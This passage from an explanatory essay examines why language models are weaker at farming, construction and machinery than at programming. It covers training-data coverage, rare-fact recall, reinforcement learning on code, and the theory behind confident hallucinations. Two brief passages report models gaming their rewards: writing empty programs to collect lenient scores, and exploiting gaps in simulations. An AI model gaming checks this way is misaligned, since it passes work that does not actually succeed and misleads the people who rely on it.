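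Web shares also omit a large source of programming text, because developers add public source code to the training data separately. The Stack v2, a collection that Hojel and colleagues used in their experiments, draws on 104.2 million repositories from the code-sharing site GitHub. Olmo 3 uses a smaller collection, filtered for educational value, with 137 billion tokens, or 1.5 percent of all the text its developers had available. They repeated it about three times, which brought source code to 409 billion tokens, or 6.9 percent of the final mix. Under the formula above with k set to 4, that share could have reached about 9 percent.

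Developers choose the proportion of code in the training text, and it can be far higher. For their experiments on programming, Hojel and colleagues trained one model on a mix of half web pages and half Python code.

A rough calculation shows how much source code adds to programming's lead over industrial topics. Web pages supply 4.51 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix. At the unfiltered topic shares that Wettig and colleagues measured, those pages would include about 99 billion tokens on software development and 77 billion on industrial topics. Adding the source code would bring programming to 508 billion tokens, between six and seven times the industrial total. With the topic shares left by the DCLM filter, the ratio would be about 17 to 1. The real ratio is different because Olmo 3's developers adjusted the topic shares, but source code alone evidently creates as wide a gap as the harsher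 of the two filters.

Even in the worst of these cases, industrial topics would have about 36 billion tokens, equivalent to 240,000 books of 150,000 tokens each. The practical fields as a whole are therefore hardly short of text, but particular facts within them may be covered rarely, and a model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training text.

Research papers narrow the gap further. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, includes more than six million papers sorted by field. Engineering has 656,021, computer science 462,320, and agricultural and food sciences 333,776, with some papers counted in more than one field. Olmo 3's training data includes 805 billion tokens from mostly academic PDFs, about twice as many as from source code. But papers concentrate on what is new. A paper on how wheat takes up nitrogen seldom explains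 how to set up a fertiliser spreader. Those instructions are more likely to be in the manufacturer's manual.

### What never reaches the corpus

Some technical text is missing from training data because it costs money. Olmo 3's PDF crawler does not bypass paywalls, and it follows site owners' instructions to crawlers. It also started from academic sites and paper repositories, which are unlikely to have workshop manuals.

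Many engineering standards are sold, not free. For example, the International Organization for Standardization sells ISO 898-1, which defines the strength classes of steel bolts, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers sells its code for boilers and pressure vessels. Suppliers' tables and textbooks often reprint individual figures from these documents, so a model may learn the strength of a class 8.8 bolt without learning the standard's test conditions or exceptions. Some official documents are free, including the building code's table of door ratings.

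Paywalled pages leave traces in the crawl. Wettig and colleagues put them in a format called "truncated", along with pages that require a login and pages that mainly describe a video or a set of pictures. Together, these made up only 0.9 percent of the corpus. That figure includes only the fragments a crawler could see, so it can't be used to estimate how much text lies behind them.

Manufacturers offer many owners' manuals as free downloads but often restrict detailed service manuals to dealers or subscribers. The limits on tables and numbers can still exclude a free manual. If the manual is included, a model trained only on text gets the torque figures and warnings but not the exploded diagram that shows where each bolt goes.

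Project drawings, maintenance logs, soil tests and inspection reports mostly stay with the people who commissioned them. Privacy filters may remove those that reach the web. Olmo 3's developers checked PDFs for personal information and considered whether each type of document was meant for the public, so they kept research papers that name their authors and removed documents such as bank statements. This step removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs, which could well include inspection reports with homeowners' names and addresses.

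Most software companies also keep their source code private. But a private web application uses mostly the same languages and libraries as thousands of public ones, so a model can learn most of what it needs from the public examples. Public descriptions of buildings are a poorer substitute for private records, because an article about a finished house rarely gives the loads on its beams or explains why the builder changed the foundations halfway through.

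Spoken knowledge enters a training corpus only if someone transcribes it. Transcripts of speech, such as interviews, lectures and podcasts, made up 2.5 percent of the corpus that Wettig and colleagues studied, and the DCLM filter raised their share to 5.1 percent. Normally nobody writes down a mechanic's advice to an apprentice, or tacit knowledge such as how a bolt feels just before its thread strips.

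## How repeated exposure to a fact turns into accuracy

Kandpal and colleagues measured how models' accuracy on a question varies with the number of training documents that mention both its subject and its answer. They call this number the question's relevant document count.

### Counting the documents behind a fact

The researchers searched 2.1 terabytes of training text with a program that treats different names for the same person, place or thing as one. They took their questions from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. They discarded questions for which the program found no relevant text, considering these probable program errors, so the results do not cover facts that are missing from the text altogether.

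The counts are rough. The researchers read one counted document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, and only 33 percent of these documents contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 percent contained something relevant. One question described a New York building by its architect and by its record as the tallest brick building of 1930, but the page gave only the architect. The 2025 paper *From Data to Knowledge* uses a stricter method, counting only single sentences that mention both the subject and the answer.

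Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (weights), answered 25 percent of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the version with 560 million parameters.

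Documents that mention a question's subject but not its answer do little to help a model answer it. Across all questions, accuracy rose with the number of documents that mention the subject. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, that number did not predict accuracy. If the same holds for machinery, a model trained on a thousand pages about a tractor will not learn the tractor's wheel-nut torque unless some of those pages give the figure.

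Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, using Natural Questions, for which five people had answered the same questions. They scored one person's answers against those of the other four and found that people were most accurate on the rarest facts. These people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the result shows that the questions are easy to understand but doesn't test whether people remember rare facts.

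Models given the right paragraph showed the same pattern and were most accurate on the rarest facts. A simple search program that added three Wikipedia paragraphs to each question also raised accuracy, especially on rare facts, although it was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for those facts. The models could evidently answer questions about rare facts when given the relevant text, but had not memorised the facts themselves.

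### Removing the documents

To test whether the documents cause the accuracy, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus. They chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the original corpus. The difference was small on questions that had only a few, because the first model had already got most of them wrong.

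The experiment has a flaw. The deletions removed about 30 percent of the corpus, and the second model trained for 30 percent fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted, but this does not correct for the shorter training. A better comparison would have removed the same amount of unrelated text from the first model's corpus. Still, the general decline was slight and the drop on well-documented facts was large, so the missing documents are the more likely cause of that drop.

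### Why training loses rare facts

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a review by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), explains that training adjusts a model's weights towards a fact, on average, in proportion to how often the fact appears. Learning a fact that appears 10,000 times reduces the total penalty a thousand times as much as learning an equally surprising one that appears 10 times. Training on other text can also overwrite what the model has begun to learn about a rare fact before that fact appears again.

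A model can reduce its penalty without learning the rare fact at all. Suppose 90 of 100 sentences about a certain size of bolt give a torque of 25 newton-metres, and the other 10, about an unusual engine, give 32. A model that has not learned to tell the engines apart does best by giving 25 a probability of 0.9 and 32 a probability of 0.1. Its average penalty is then

−0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 0.33

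compared with 0.69 if it gave both figures a probability of 0.5. Just over half of the possible saving comes from learning the usual figure, and the model will now probably answer 25 when someone asks about the unusual engine. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a model that assumes anyone born in 18th-century France was a peasant.

A model's size also limits how many facts it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people, with details chosen at random so that a model could not guess them. They measured what the models learned in bits. For example, a torque value with 1,000 equally likely possibilities takes about 10 bits to store. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore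 hold roughly 4.2 million biographies of 47.6 bits each after 1,000 exposures, but only 2.1 million after 100, leaving aside the space for names.

At 1 bit per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters would have room for 100 billion torque figures. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest models in these experiments had only half a billion parameters. A real model also needs capacity for language and reasoning. Still, when a large model gets a particular torque wrong, lack of space seems an unlikely reason. It is more plausible that the figure appeared too few times in the training data, since many practical facts probably appear far fewer than 100 times.

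How much a model learns about a fact also depends on the rest of the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the experiment with seven-eighths of the text describing 100 million other people, each too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. At 100 exposures, the models stored up to 20 times less of the useful knowledge than without this filler. Raising the exposures to 1,000 nearly closed the gap, with storage 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures and no filler. Filler that repeated facts about the same 1,000 people did no harm. So large numbers of one-off details, such as product serial numbers, may interfere with learning facts about tractors more than frequent repetition of famous facts does. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address might, reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold.

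In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with web text and found that competition between the two can produce a sharp threshold for learning. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 25 percent or less of the mix, and began to learn steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, it still learned almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times.

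Their explanation is that a model with limited capacity uses it where it reduces the average penalty most. Until a fact is common enough, storing it saves less than improving the prediction of ordinary web text. The threshold frequency f falls with the model's capacity M:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here α describes how quickly the penalty on web text falls as models grow. In an experiment with models of different sizes, the exponent α + 1 was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer.

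### Newer models and the old forecast

The link between frequency and accuracy persists in newer models. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on ten models with public training text, including the OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In all ten, accuracy rose with the number of times the subject appeared in that text.

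Changes to the spelling or punctuation of a name in the question had little effect, but models often stopped answering correctly when an abbreviation such as NYT replaced the full name. This could be a particular problem in the trades, where a mechanic may use an abbreviation or local name that differs from the one in the manual.

Kandpal and colleagues also forecast how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts as accurately as humans. They plotted the BLOOM models' accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of model size, and extended the line to human accuracy. They give the required size as one quadrillion parameters (10^15) in the introduction, but as more than one quintillion (10^18) in the detailed analysis. Even the smaller figure is over 5,000 times the size of BLOOM-176B.

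Scores on closed-book questions have since risen much faster than that forecast implied. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) introduced 1,000 short factual questions, and GPT-5 answered 51 percent of them correctly without tools. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page that the model, released in February 2026, scored 74 percent, and that the best model the group had tested by December scored 94 percent.

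Part of this rise could come from a change in the instructions. Since August 2026, Epoch AI has told models to guess when unsure, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. But GPT-5 had left only 5 percent of the questions unanswered, so guessing cannot explain most of the rise. A more serious limitation is that the questions were chosen partly because earlier models failed them, and nobody sorted them by how often the facts appear in training text. The scores therefore cast doubt on the forecast but do not test it directly.

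Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested rare facts more systematically, with questions in seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4 percent overall. OpenAI does not publish the model's size, but Li estimates from the score that it holds as much knowledge as an open model with 1.7 to 17 trillion parameters, still far below a quadrillion. In the most obscure tier, the leading models scored about 22 to 28 percent, and some of that was luck. Li sorted the questions by which models could answer them, so the tiers are partly circular.

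Li's results suggest why the old forecast failed. Within each tier, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve as models grow, staying low, then climbing steeply, then leveling off. In the sixth tier, the open models gained only 7.7 points for each tenfold increase in size, and one with 1.6 trillion parameters scored 16.5 percent. At that rate, a model would need several quintillion parameters to reach GPT-5.5's score of 67.4 percent. The way the questions were sorted exaggerates this jump. Still, Kandpal and colleagues may likewise have extrapolated from the flat lower part of a curve. Their models were also trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, whereas the Olmo 3 mix has about six trillion.

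Across Li's open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 points to overall accuracy. Among models of the same size, those released in 2026 were hardly more accurate than those released in 2023.

Some of the remaining errors involve facts that a model has stored but fails to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them with subject and answer reversed.

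The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most and least visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages. The recall figures cover only facts that the model had stored.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most visited pages (%) | Least visited pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5 | 94.5 |
| Recalled without reasoning | 84.6 | 63.3 |
| Recalled with reasoning | 95.9 | 83.4 |

Models do worse on the rarer of these Wikipedia facts mainly because they fail to recall what they have stored, and reasoning before answering recovers some of the loss. *Thinking to Recall* (2026), which compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off, attributes such gains partly to related facts that a model writes down before it answers. This weakens the view that models miss rare facts because they lack the capacity to store them. But developers favour Wikipedia as training text, so even its least visited pages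 are probably better covered than a torque figure in a single service manual, which a model may well never have stored.

### From facts to fields

A field's total volume of text does not show how often each of its facts appears. The smaller supply of text about farming and building is therefore not enough to explain why models know less about them. The table compares two invented fields of equal size.

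| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts mentioned 100 times each | 100 | 50 |
| Facts mentioned once each | 0 | 5,000 |
| Total mentions | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Suppose a model correctly answers 90 percent of questions about the common facts and 20 percent of questions about facts it saw once. It scores 90 percent in field A. In field B, it scores 55 percent if facts come up in proportion to how often they are mentioned, but only 21 percent if every fact is equally likely to come up. A mechanic's questions may be closer to the second case, because they depend on which machine needs repair and not on how much people have written about it. The share of facts seen only once also affects how often a model gives confident wrong answers.

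Gu and colleagues found the same effect in real training. A model with 410 million parameters had learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies. When the researchers removed half of the biographies and let the rest fill the same share of the training text, accuracy rose from near zero to 37 percent.

Most subjects are rarely mentioned in real text. *LMEnt* (2025) groups about 4.3 million subjects by how often a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens links to them. About 23 percent have one link, another 51 percent have 2 to 10, and only 0.3 percent have more than 1,000. Even among countries, *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that a few account for a large share of the mentions in OLMo 2's training text.

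Machinery probably has more one-off facts than programming. Each engine has its own torque figures, perhaps printed in only one manual, whereas thousands of public programs use the same library functions. But programming has obscure libraries too, and these studies used mainly encyclopedic questions, so they don't show which field has more one-off facts. Someone could count practical facts in an open corpus such as Olmo 3's, but would need a program that also finds numbers such as torque figures. There is less evidence from specialised fields, and most of it comes from other fields, such as medicine. Badhe and colleagues cite a medical study in which openly available models missed about 60 percent of rare diseases, even when the prompt included the patients' symptoms.

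Models can also apply knowledge from one field to another. A model can learn how steel bends from texts on physics or aircraft and apply it to a barn roof, so a count of construction documents understates what it can learn about structures. Models need repetition to learn procedures too, and Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when models learned to calculate the slope of a line. But a model can practice that calculation on text from many fields, whereas it can learn the torque specification for a particular engine only from text about that engine.

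A model can also derive many engineering answers. For a simply supported beam under an even load, the largest bending moment is w × L² / 8, where w is the load per metre and L the span. A load of 5 kilonewtons per metre over 4 metres gives 10 kilonewton-metres. A model that knows the formula can work this out for a beam that no document describes. Li excluded questions of this kind because reasoning has improved quickly even in small models, while the recall of facts has not. By contrast, no formula gives the minimum load that a building code sets for the beam, so the model has to have memorised the figure or look it up.

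## Why programming also gains from automatic checking

Developers can improve a model's programming without finding more text about it. The model writes programs, a computer runs them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a program can verify each answer. The method is much harder to apply to farming or building, so it may explain part of the gap that the supply of text does not.

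### How the training works on code

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, used this method to teach small models five less common programming languages, including Fortran, an old language that scientists still use. The training repeats five steps:

1. The trainer picks a task from a set of 5,369 programming contest problems. Each comes with sample inputs and the correct outputs. For a program that should print "True" when a number is not prime, the input 10 must give "True" and the input 2 must give "False".
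2. The model writes 32 programs for the task. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
3. A separate, sealed-off environment compiles each program, runs it on the sample inputs and stops it if it takes too long.
4. A program earns a reward of 1 if all its outputs are correct and 0 otherwise.
5. The trainer compares the 32 rewards and adjusts the model's weights.

The size of the adjustment depends on how a program did relative to the others:

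A = (R − mean of the 32 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 32 rewards)

If 4 of the 32 programs pass, each passing program gets an A of about +2.6 and each failing one about −0.4. Training then makes the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less likely. If all 32 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the task, so it has to succeed occasionally before it can improve.

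A model can learn from automatic checking even if it rarely succeeds at first. Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, initially passed the tests with only 158 of about 172,000 Fortran programs, or 0.09 percent. After one pass through the problems, its score on a separate Fortran test rose from 0 to 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 6 percent. The instructions included tips on common Fortran mistakes during training, but not in the final test.

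*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes running the code as the most faithful check available for this kind of task, and one that takes relatively few resources. It is still imperfect, since a program can pass every test and fail on an untested input. Models also exploit lenient scoring. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried rewarding programs that ran without errors but gave wrong output, models tended to learn tricks such as writing empty programs.

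### The same training on a farm and a building site

A model can write 32 fertiliser and spraying plans for a wheat field as quickly as 32 programs, but scoring the plans takes a growing season and at least 32 plots of similar soil. A plot may do well just because it drains better, so each plan needs several plots. The Fortran training made about 1,340 updates, one after another. At one harvest a year, the same number of updates would take more than 1,300 years.

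Using more attempts per update shortens the wait but requires more land. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes training runs of only 200 steps, with 8,192 answers per step. Matching that with wheat trials would take 200 years and at least 8,192 plots.

Crop plans also have no agreed score. The plan with the highest yield may add more in costs than the extra grain is worth, or let nitrate wash into a stream. A farmer in debt may prefer a plan that never fails badly to one with a better average. A program could combine these aims into one number, but someone would have to decide how much each aim counts.

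A crew also cannot try 32 repairs on the same leaking roof, because the first repair changes the roof. A computer can give every program a clean start, and a bad program wastes only a few seconds of computing, whereas a bad repair can bring down a ceiling. Even if a repair keeps the ceiling dry in the next storm, it may not last ten years.

Simulation can avoid much of this delay and cost when the physics is well understood, and some engineering benchmarks already score designs this way.

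| Task | What a simulation can check | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sizing a beam | Stress and sag under given loads | Loads or supports that differ in the real building |
| Designing a linkage | Range of motion, collisions between parts | Wear, difficult assembly |
| Programming a machine tool | Collisions, shape of the finished part | Vibration, poor clamping |
| Heating a building | Energy use in a typical year | Gaps left in the insulation |
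| Scheduling irrigation | Expected yield under past weather | Pests, uneven soil |

A model trained on simulations can learn to exploit whatever they leave out. If a crop simulation has no insects, it will reward a plan that uses no insecticide. Finding the source of a roof leak is hard to simulate because the challenge is to discover how that particular roof was built and what has happened to it since.

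Another option is to have a second model judge the answers. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, did this for science questions, whose answers people can word in many ways. They kept about 3,600 of 232,000 science questions, less than 2 percent, but 56 percent of their programming problems. One reason for the gap is that the judge was less reliable than a test suite, so they filtered the science questions more strictly. The method also needs a reference answer for every question, which nobody has for a new repair.

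### Programming languages with little text

Rare programming languages help separate the effect of automatic checking from the effect of the amount of text. A computer can run a Fortran program as easily as a Python one, but The Stack v2, a large public code collection, has about 200 gigabytes of Python and only 2 of Fortran. Models are not as good at rare languages, so being easy to check is not enough.

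Without special help, language models do badly in programming languages with little published code, even when they can run their programs and see the results. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 short problems in Python, JavaScript and five languages invented as puzzles or jokes. The best models solved all 80 in Python. In the puzzle languages, no model solved more than about 11 percent, even with the documentation in its instructions and up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. GitHub has 684,596 repositories labelled as Python and 2,028 labelled as Brainfuck, the most common of the five. These languages are also awkward by design (Brainfuck has just eight commands, each a single symbol), so lack of text is not the only reason for the low scores.

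Cangjie is a fairer test because it is new but not deliberately difficult. Huawei released it in 2024 as an ordinary language for writing apps. In *Can LLM Coding Assistants Support Emerging Programming Languages?*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) translated 248 Python exercises into Cangjie to create a test called CangjieBench. They did not report Python scores, but 164 of the exercises come from HumanEval, a standard Python test. Sharma and Chopra report that leading models score 85 to 95 percent on HumanEval. The table shows GPT-5's results on those 164 exercises in Cangjie.

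| Help given to GPT-5 | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
| Summary of Cangjie's syntax | 64.0 |
| Documentation and a compiler, used over many steps | 84.8 |
| Summary of the syntax, ten attempts per exercise | 96.3 |

The summary closed most of the gap with Python, though it is only about 2,100 tokens long. Without it, 84 percent of the failed programs across all six models tested used syntax from other languages. For example, models left out the parentheses that Cangjie requires around a condition. A model might make the same kind of mistake by giving the common torque figure for a rare engine. Adding a correct Python solution to the summary lowered GPT-5's score from 64.0 to 44.5 percent.

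The last row of the table shows how useful checking is after training. It counts an exercise as solved if any of the ten programs passes the tests. A programmer with a test suite can run all ten and keep one that works. A grower choosing among ten spraying plans has no such test and has to guess which will work.

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, measured the effects of documentation and automatic checking in one experiment. On 155 exercises in the programming language Cangjie, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max solved 7.7 percent without help, 53.6 percent when it could search the documentation, and 73.6 percent when it could also run and test its programs. The documentation therefore added 46 percentage points, and checking added another 20. They did not test checking without the documentation, so the effect of checking alone is unknown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.2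 percent without help and 81.9 percent with both kinds of help.

With enough checking, the strongest models can do well even in the puzzle languages. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models run unlimited trial programs. GPT-5.4 solved 98.8 percent of the Brainfuck problems, compared with 6.2 percent when it was limited to five rounds of feedback. It often wrote Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, and when the researchers prohibited this, it solved only 29 of the 80 problems. Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, solved 4 of 80 under the original rules, and extra trial runs hardly helped it.

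GPT-5.4 could thus use its knowledge of a well-documented language to make up for a lack of text about a rare one, because it could test the result. Engineers do something similar when they turn a problem into equations and solve them by computer. But a compiler cannot check whether a figure for a particular pump's bearing clearance is correct.

### Whether the training helps other fields

The evidence is mixed on whether training models on code and mathematics also improves them in fields such as farming and building, which would then benefit without automatic checks of their own. According to *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained this way gained an average of 11.08 percentage points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, but lost 0.27 on tasks that depend heavily on knowledge.

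Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained models on one area at a time and tested them on six. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training came from another area. Scores in logic puzzles, reading tables and predicting what a program will do rose much less unless the training included those tasks. The researchers suggest this is because models see more mathematics, code and science in pretraining, so later training has more existing ability to draw out. If so, practical fields with little written documentation should also gain little from training on code, but the study did not test any such fields.

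Results also depend on the model and the kind of training. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse. Training on code mostly helped a model that could already follow instructions, but had mixed effects on a base model. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), training on mathematics raised a statistical lower limit on performance in all three other areas tested, by up to 25.9 points.

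*SuperGPQA*, the graduate-level test, is more informative because it covers agriculture. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored almost as high as the older o1 in science but 10 points lower in agriculture.

| Discipline | o1 (%) | o3-mini, high (%) | o3-mini, low (%) | DeepSeek-V3 (%) | DeepSeek-R1-Zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 61.8 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 48.3 | 59.9 |
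| Engineering | 59.2 | 56.4 | 48.2 | 47.2 | 60.3 |
| Agriculture | 50.9 | 41.0 | 37.3 | 41.2 | 53.8 |
| History | 61.0 | 36.8 | 32.9 | 47.2 | 58.6 |

OpenAI may have trained o3-mini on mathematics and code at the expense of farming, but o3-mini is also a smaller model, and smaller models store fewer facts, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of training and size. The drop in history was even larger, at 24 points, which suggests a general loss of factual knowledge. *SuperGPQA* raises another possibility, that test questions leaked into the training data and kept the science and engineering scores high.

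Comparing o3-mini at its low and high reasoning settings shows the effect of longer reasoning without a difference in model size. Scores were about 8 points higher at the high setting in science and engineering, but only about 4 points higher in agriculture and history. Longer reasoning helps most on questions that need calculation, and few of the agriculture questions need it.

The two DeepSeek models are also the same size. DeepSeek made R1-Zero from V3's base model using reinforcement learning with automatic checks, mainly on mathematics, code and similar problems. R1-Zero scored 12.6 points higher than V3 in agriculture, almost the same as its 13.1-point lead in engineering. The comparison is imperfect because V3 was fine-tuned differently and the testers allowed it 4,000 tokens per answer, compared with 32,000 for R1-Zero. Still, agriculture gained far more than the results in *Breaking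 Barriers* suggest.

Better recall could explain the difference. Models that reason before answering recall more of the facts they have stored. DeepSeek's models, with 671 billion parameters, can store far more facts than the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained. Practising on code might help a large model recall facts it has already learned about wheat, though it would not teach the model any new ones.

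In pretraining experiments with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) found that adding standalone programs made models better at programming but tended to make them worse at tasks that need a lot of knowledge. A developer who adds code to attract programming customers may therefore make the model worse at those tasks.

### Why developers invest in programming

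Progress in a field also depends on whether someone pays for the work. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter to readers, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes improving models as piecemeal and laborious. To make a model good at a niche subject, researchers may have to find or generate large amounts of data and clean it. To teach it a skill such as using a web browser, they may have to build many simulated environments for it to practice in.

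AI companies have good reasons to do this work for programming first. Their staff write code every day, so they notice when a model does it badly and can write the tests themselves. Programmers also pay for the results. For farming or construction, a company would first have to hire people who can recognize a good answer, and most of its engineers could not tell whether those people were right.

Extending the training to another programming language also takes little work. Once Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues had built their system, adding Fortran took about an hour, because the same problems and tests work in any language. A simulation of wheat, by contrast, is little help in checking a roof repair.

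Commercial incentives also differ within programming. Sharma and Chopra chose their puzzle languages partly because companies have no financial reason to train models on them. *SuperGPQA* suggests that developers' focus on engineering also helps explain why the ten best models score so similarly in it, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points compared with 8.5 in history. But the standard deviation in agriculture is 5.6 points, and developers seem unlikely to have focused on that subject.

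By spending money, AI developers could close some of the gap in automatic checking faster than they could close the gap in text. Many manufacturers and engineering firms already have simulations of their products and records of past designs, which a developer could pay to turn into training tasks. Small builders and farmers are less likely to have anything similar to sell.

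## Why thin knowledge produces confident errors

When a model has not learned the wheel-nut torque of a particular tractor, the most useful reply is that it does not know, but models often give a figure anyway. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each answer sounded certain, so a reader could tell that the model was guessing only by comparing them.

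Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to two causes. Pretraining leaves base models bound to get some rare facts wrong, and the tests developers then use to compare models give credit for a lucky guess but none for declining to answer.

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a well-calibrated base model must state some falsehoods even if its pretraining corpus contains none. The proof uses an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If 30 percent of the factual statements in a large random sample give facts that appear only once in the sample, then about 30 percent of further statements drawn the same way will give facts that do not appear in the sample at all.

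A base model learns to produce each kind of statement about as often as people write it. If 30 percent of what people write about machine specifications is missing from the corpus, about 30 percent of the specifications the model produces will also be missing from it. Nothing in the corpus shows which of these are true. If a torque value is missing from the corpus, and there are 199 plausible wrong values for the one right one, nearly all of the model's figures for it will be wrong.

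Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can abstain. Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with a reply, and S the number of questions that the corpus answers exactly once. The ratio S/N is the singleton rate. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ S/N − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures miscalibration. The error rate is the share of all replies that are wrong, which differs from the hallucination rate. The limit cannot be much higher than this, because a calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues describe has an error rate of about S/N.

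The proof uses the model to classify a list of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods. A statement is labelled true if the model gives it more than a certain small probability. The model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice the share of the list that this procedure mislabels. Mislabelling is common for arbitrary facts such as birthdays.

The miscalibration δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above that cut-off and how often such statements occur in the text. Pretraining should keep δ small, because if the model's probabilities for these statements were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would reduce the training penalty.

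### An example with machine specifications

Suppose a corpus has 100 million examples that state a machine specification, covering 35 million different specifications. Of these, 30 million appear once and the other 5 million appear 14 times each. The singleton rate is 30 million out of 100 million, or 30 percent. (It is not the 86 percent of specifications that appear once, because the formula divides by the number of examples.) With 199 plausible wrong values for each specification and a δ of 0.02, the limit is

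0.30 − 0.010 − 0.015 − 0.020 ≈ 0.255

The base model will therefore get at least about a quarter of the questions wrong if people ask about each specification as often as the corpus mentions it. A mechanic with an unusual machine would probably see a higher error rate.

Now suppose that only 5 million of 100 million examples about programming libraries were one-offs. The same formula gives a lower limit of about half a percent. These counts are invented, and real ones could narrow the difference or reverse it.

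The formula is useful only for large collections of facts. With 10,000 examples instead of 100 million, the third term alone is 0.90, so the limit falls below zero and rules nothing out.

Developers may themselves create facts that appear only once in a training corpus. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers put effort into removing duplicates, and a specification copied across many pages may then survive on only one. A larger corpus may not help, because in many collections the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

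### What the result assumes

The result holds under idealised conditions in which the training text contains no errors, the examples are independent, the facts do not change, and plausible falsehoods far outnumber truths. The most important condition is that the facts are arbitrary, meaning that the corpus gives no reason to think one unseen answer more likely than another. Kalai and Vempala relax this condition somewhat, but their limit weakens as unseen facts become more predictable.

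Mistakes in real training text would probably raise the error rate. Other departures from the ideal could lower it, and Kalai and Vempala suggest documents with several facts as a possible example. *Innovation* (2026) points out that their framework defines a fact as anything the source of the training text might state. A correct torque value that a model worked out for itself could then count as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala avoid this problem by excluding what they call systematic facts, such as arithmetic, which a model can get right by learning the rule.

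Facts that appear only once in the training data cannot explain every error. Models are known for inventing books and articles, even though most real titles appear in several places, such as citations, indexes and authors' web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause. Models can also fail to recall facts they have stored, which accounts for many errors about little-visited Wikipedia pages.

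The result also doesn't show that base models are overconfident. If a torque specification was missing from its training data, a calibrated model might give each of 200 figures a probability of half a percent. It then has to write one of them, and because it imitates manuals, which state torques without hedging, "32 newton-metres" reads the same whether its probability was half a percent or 99 percent.

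### Grading that rewards a guess

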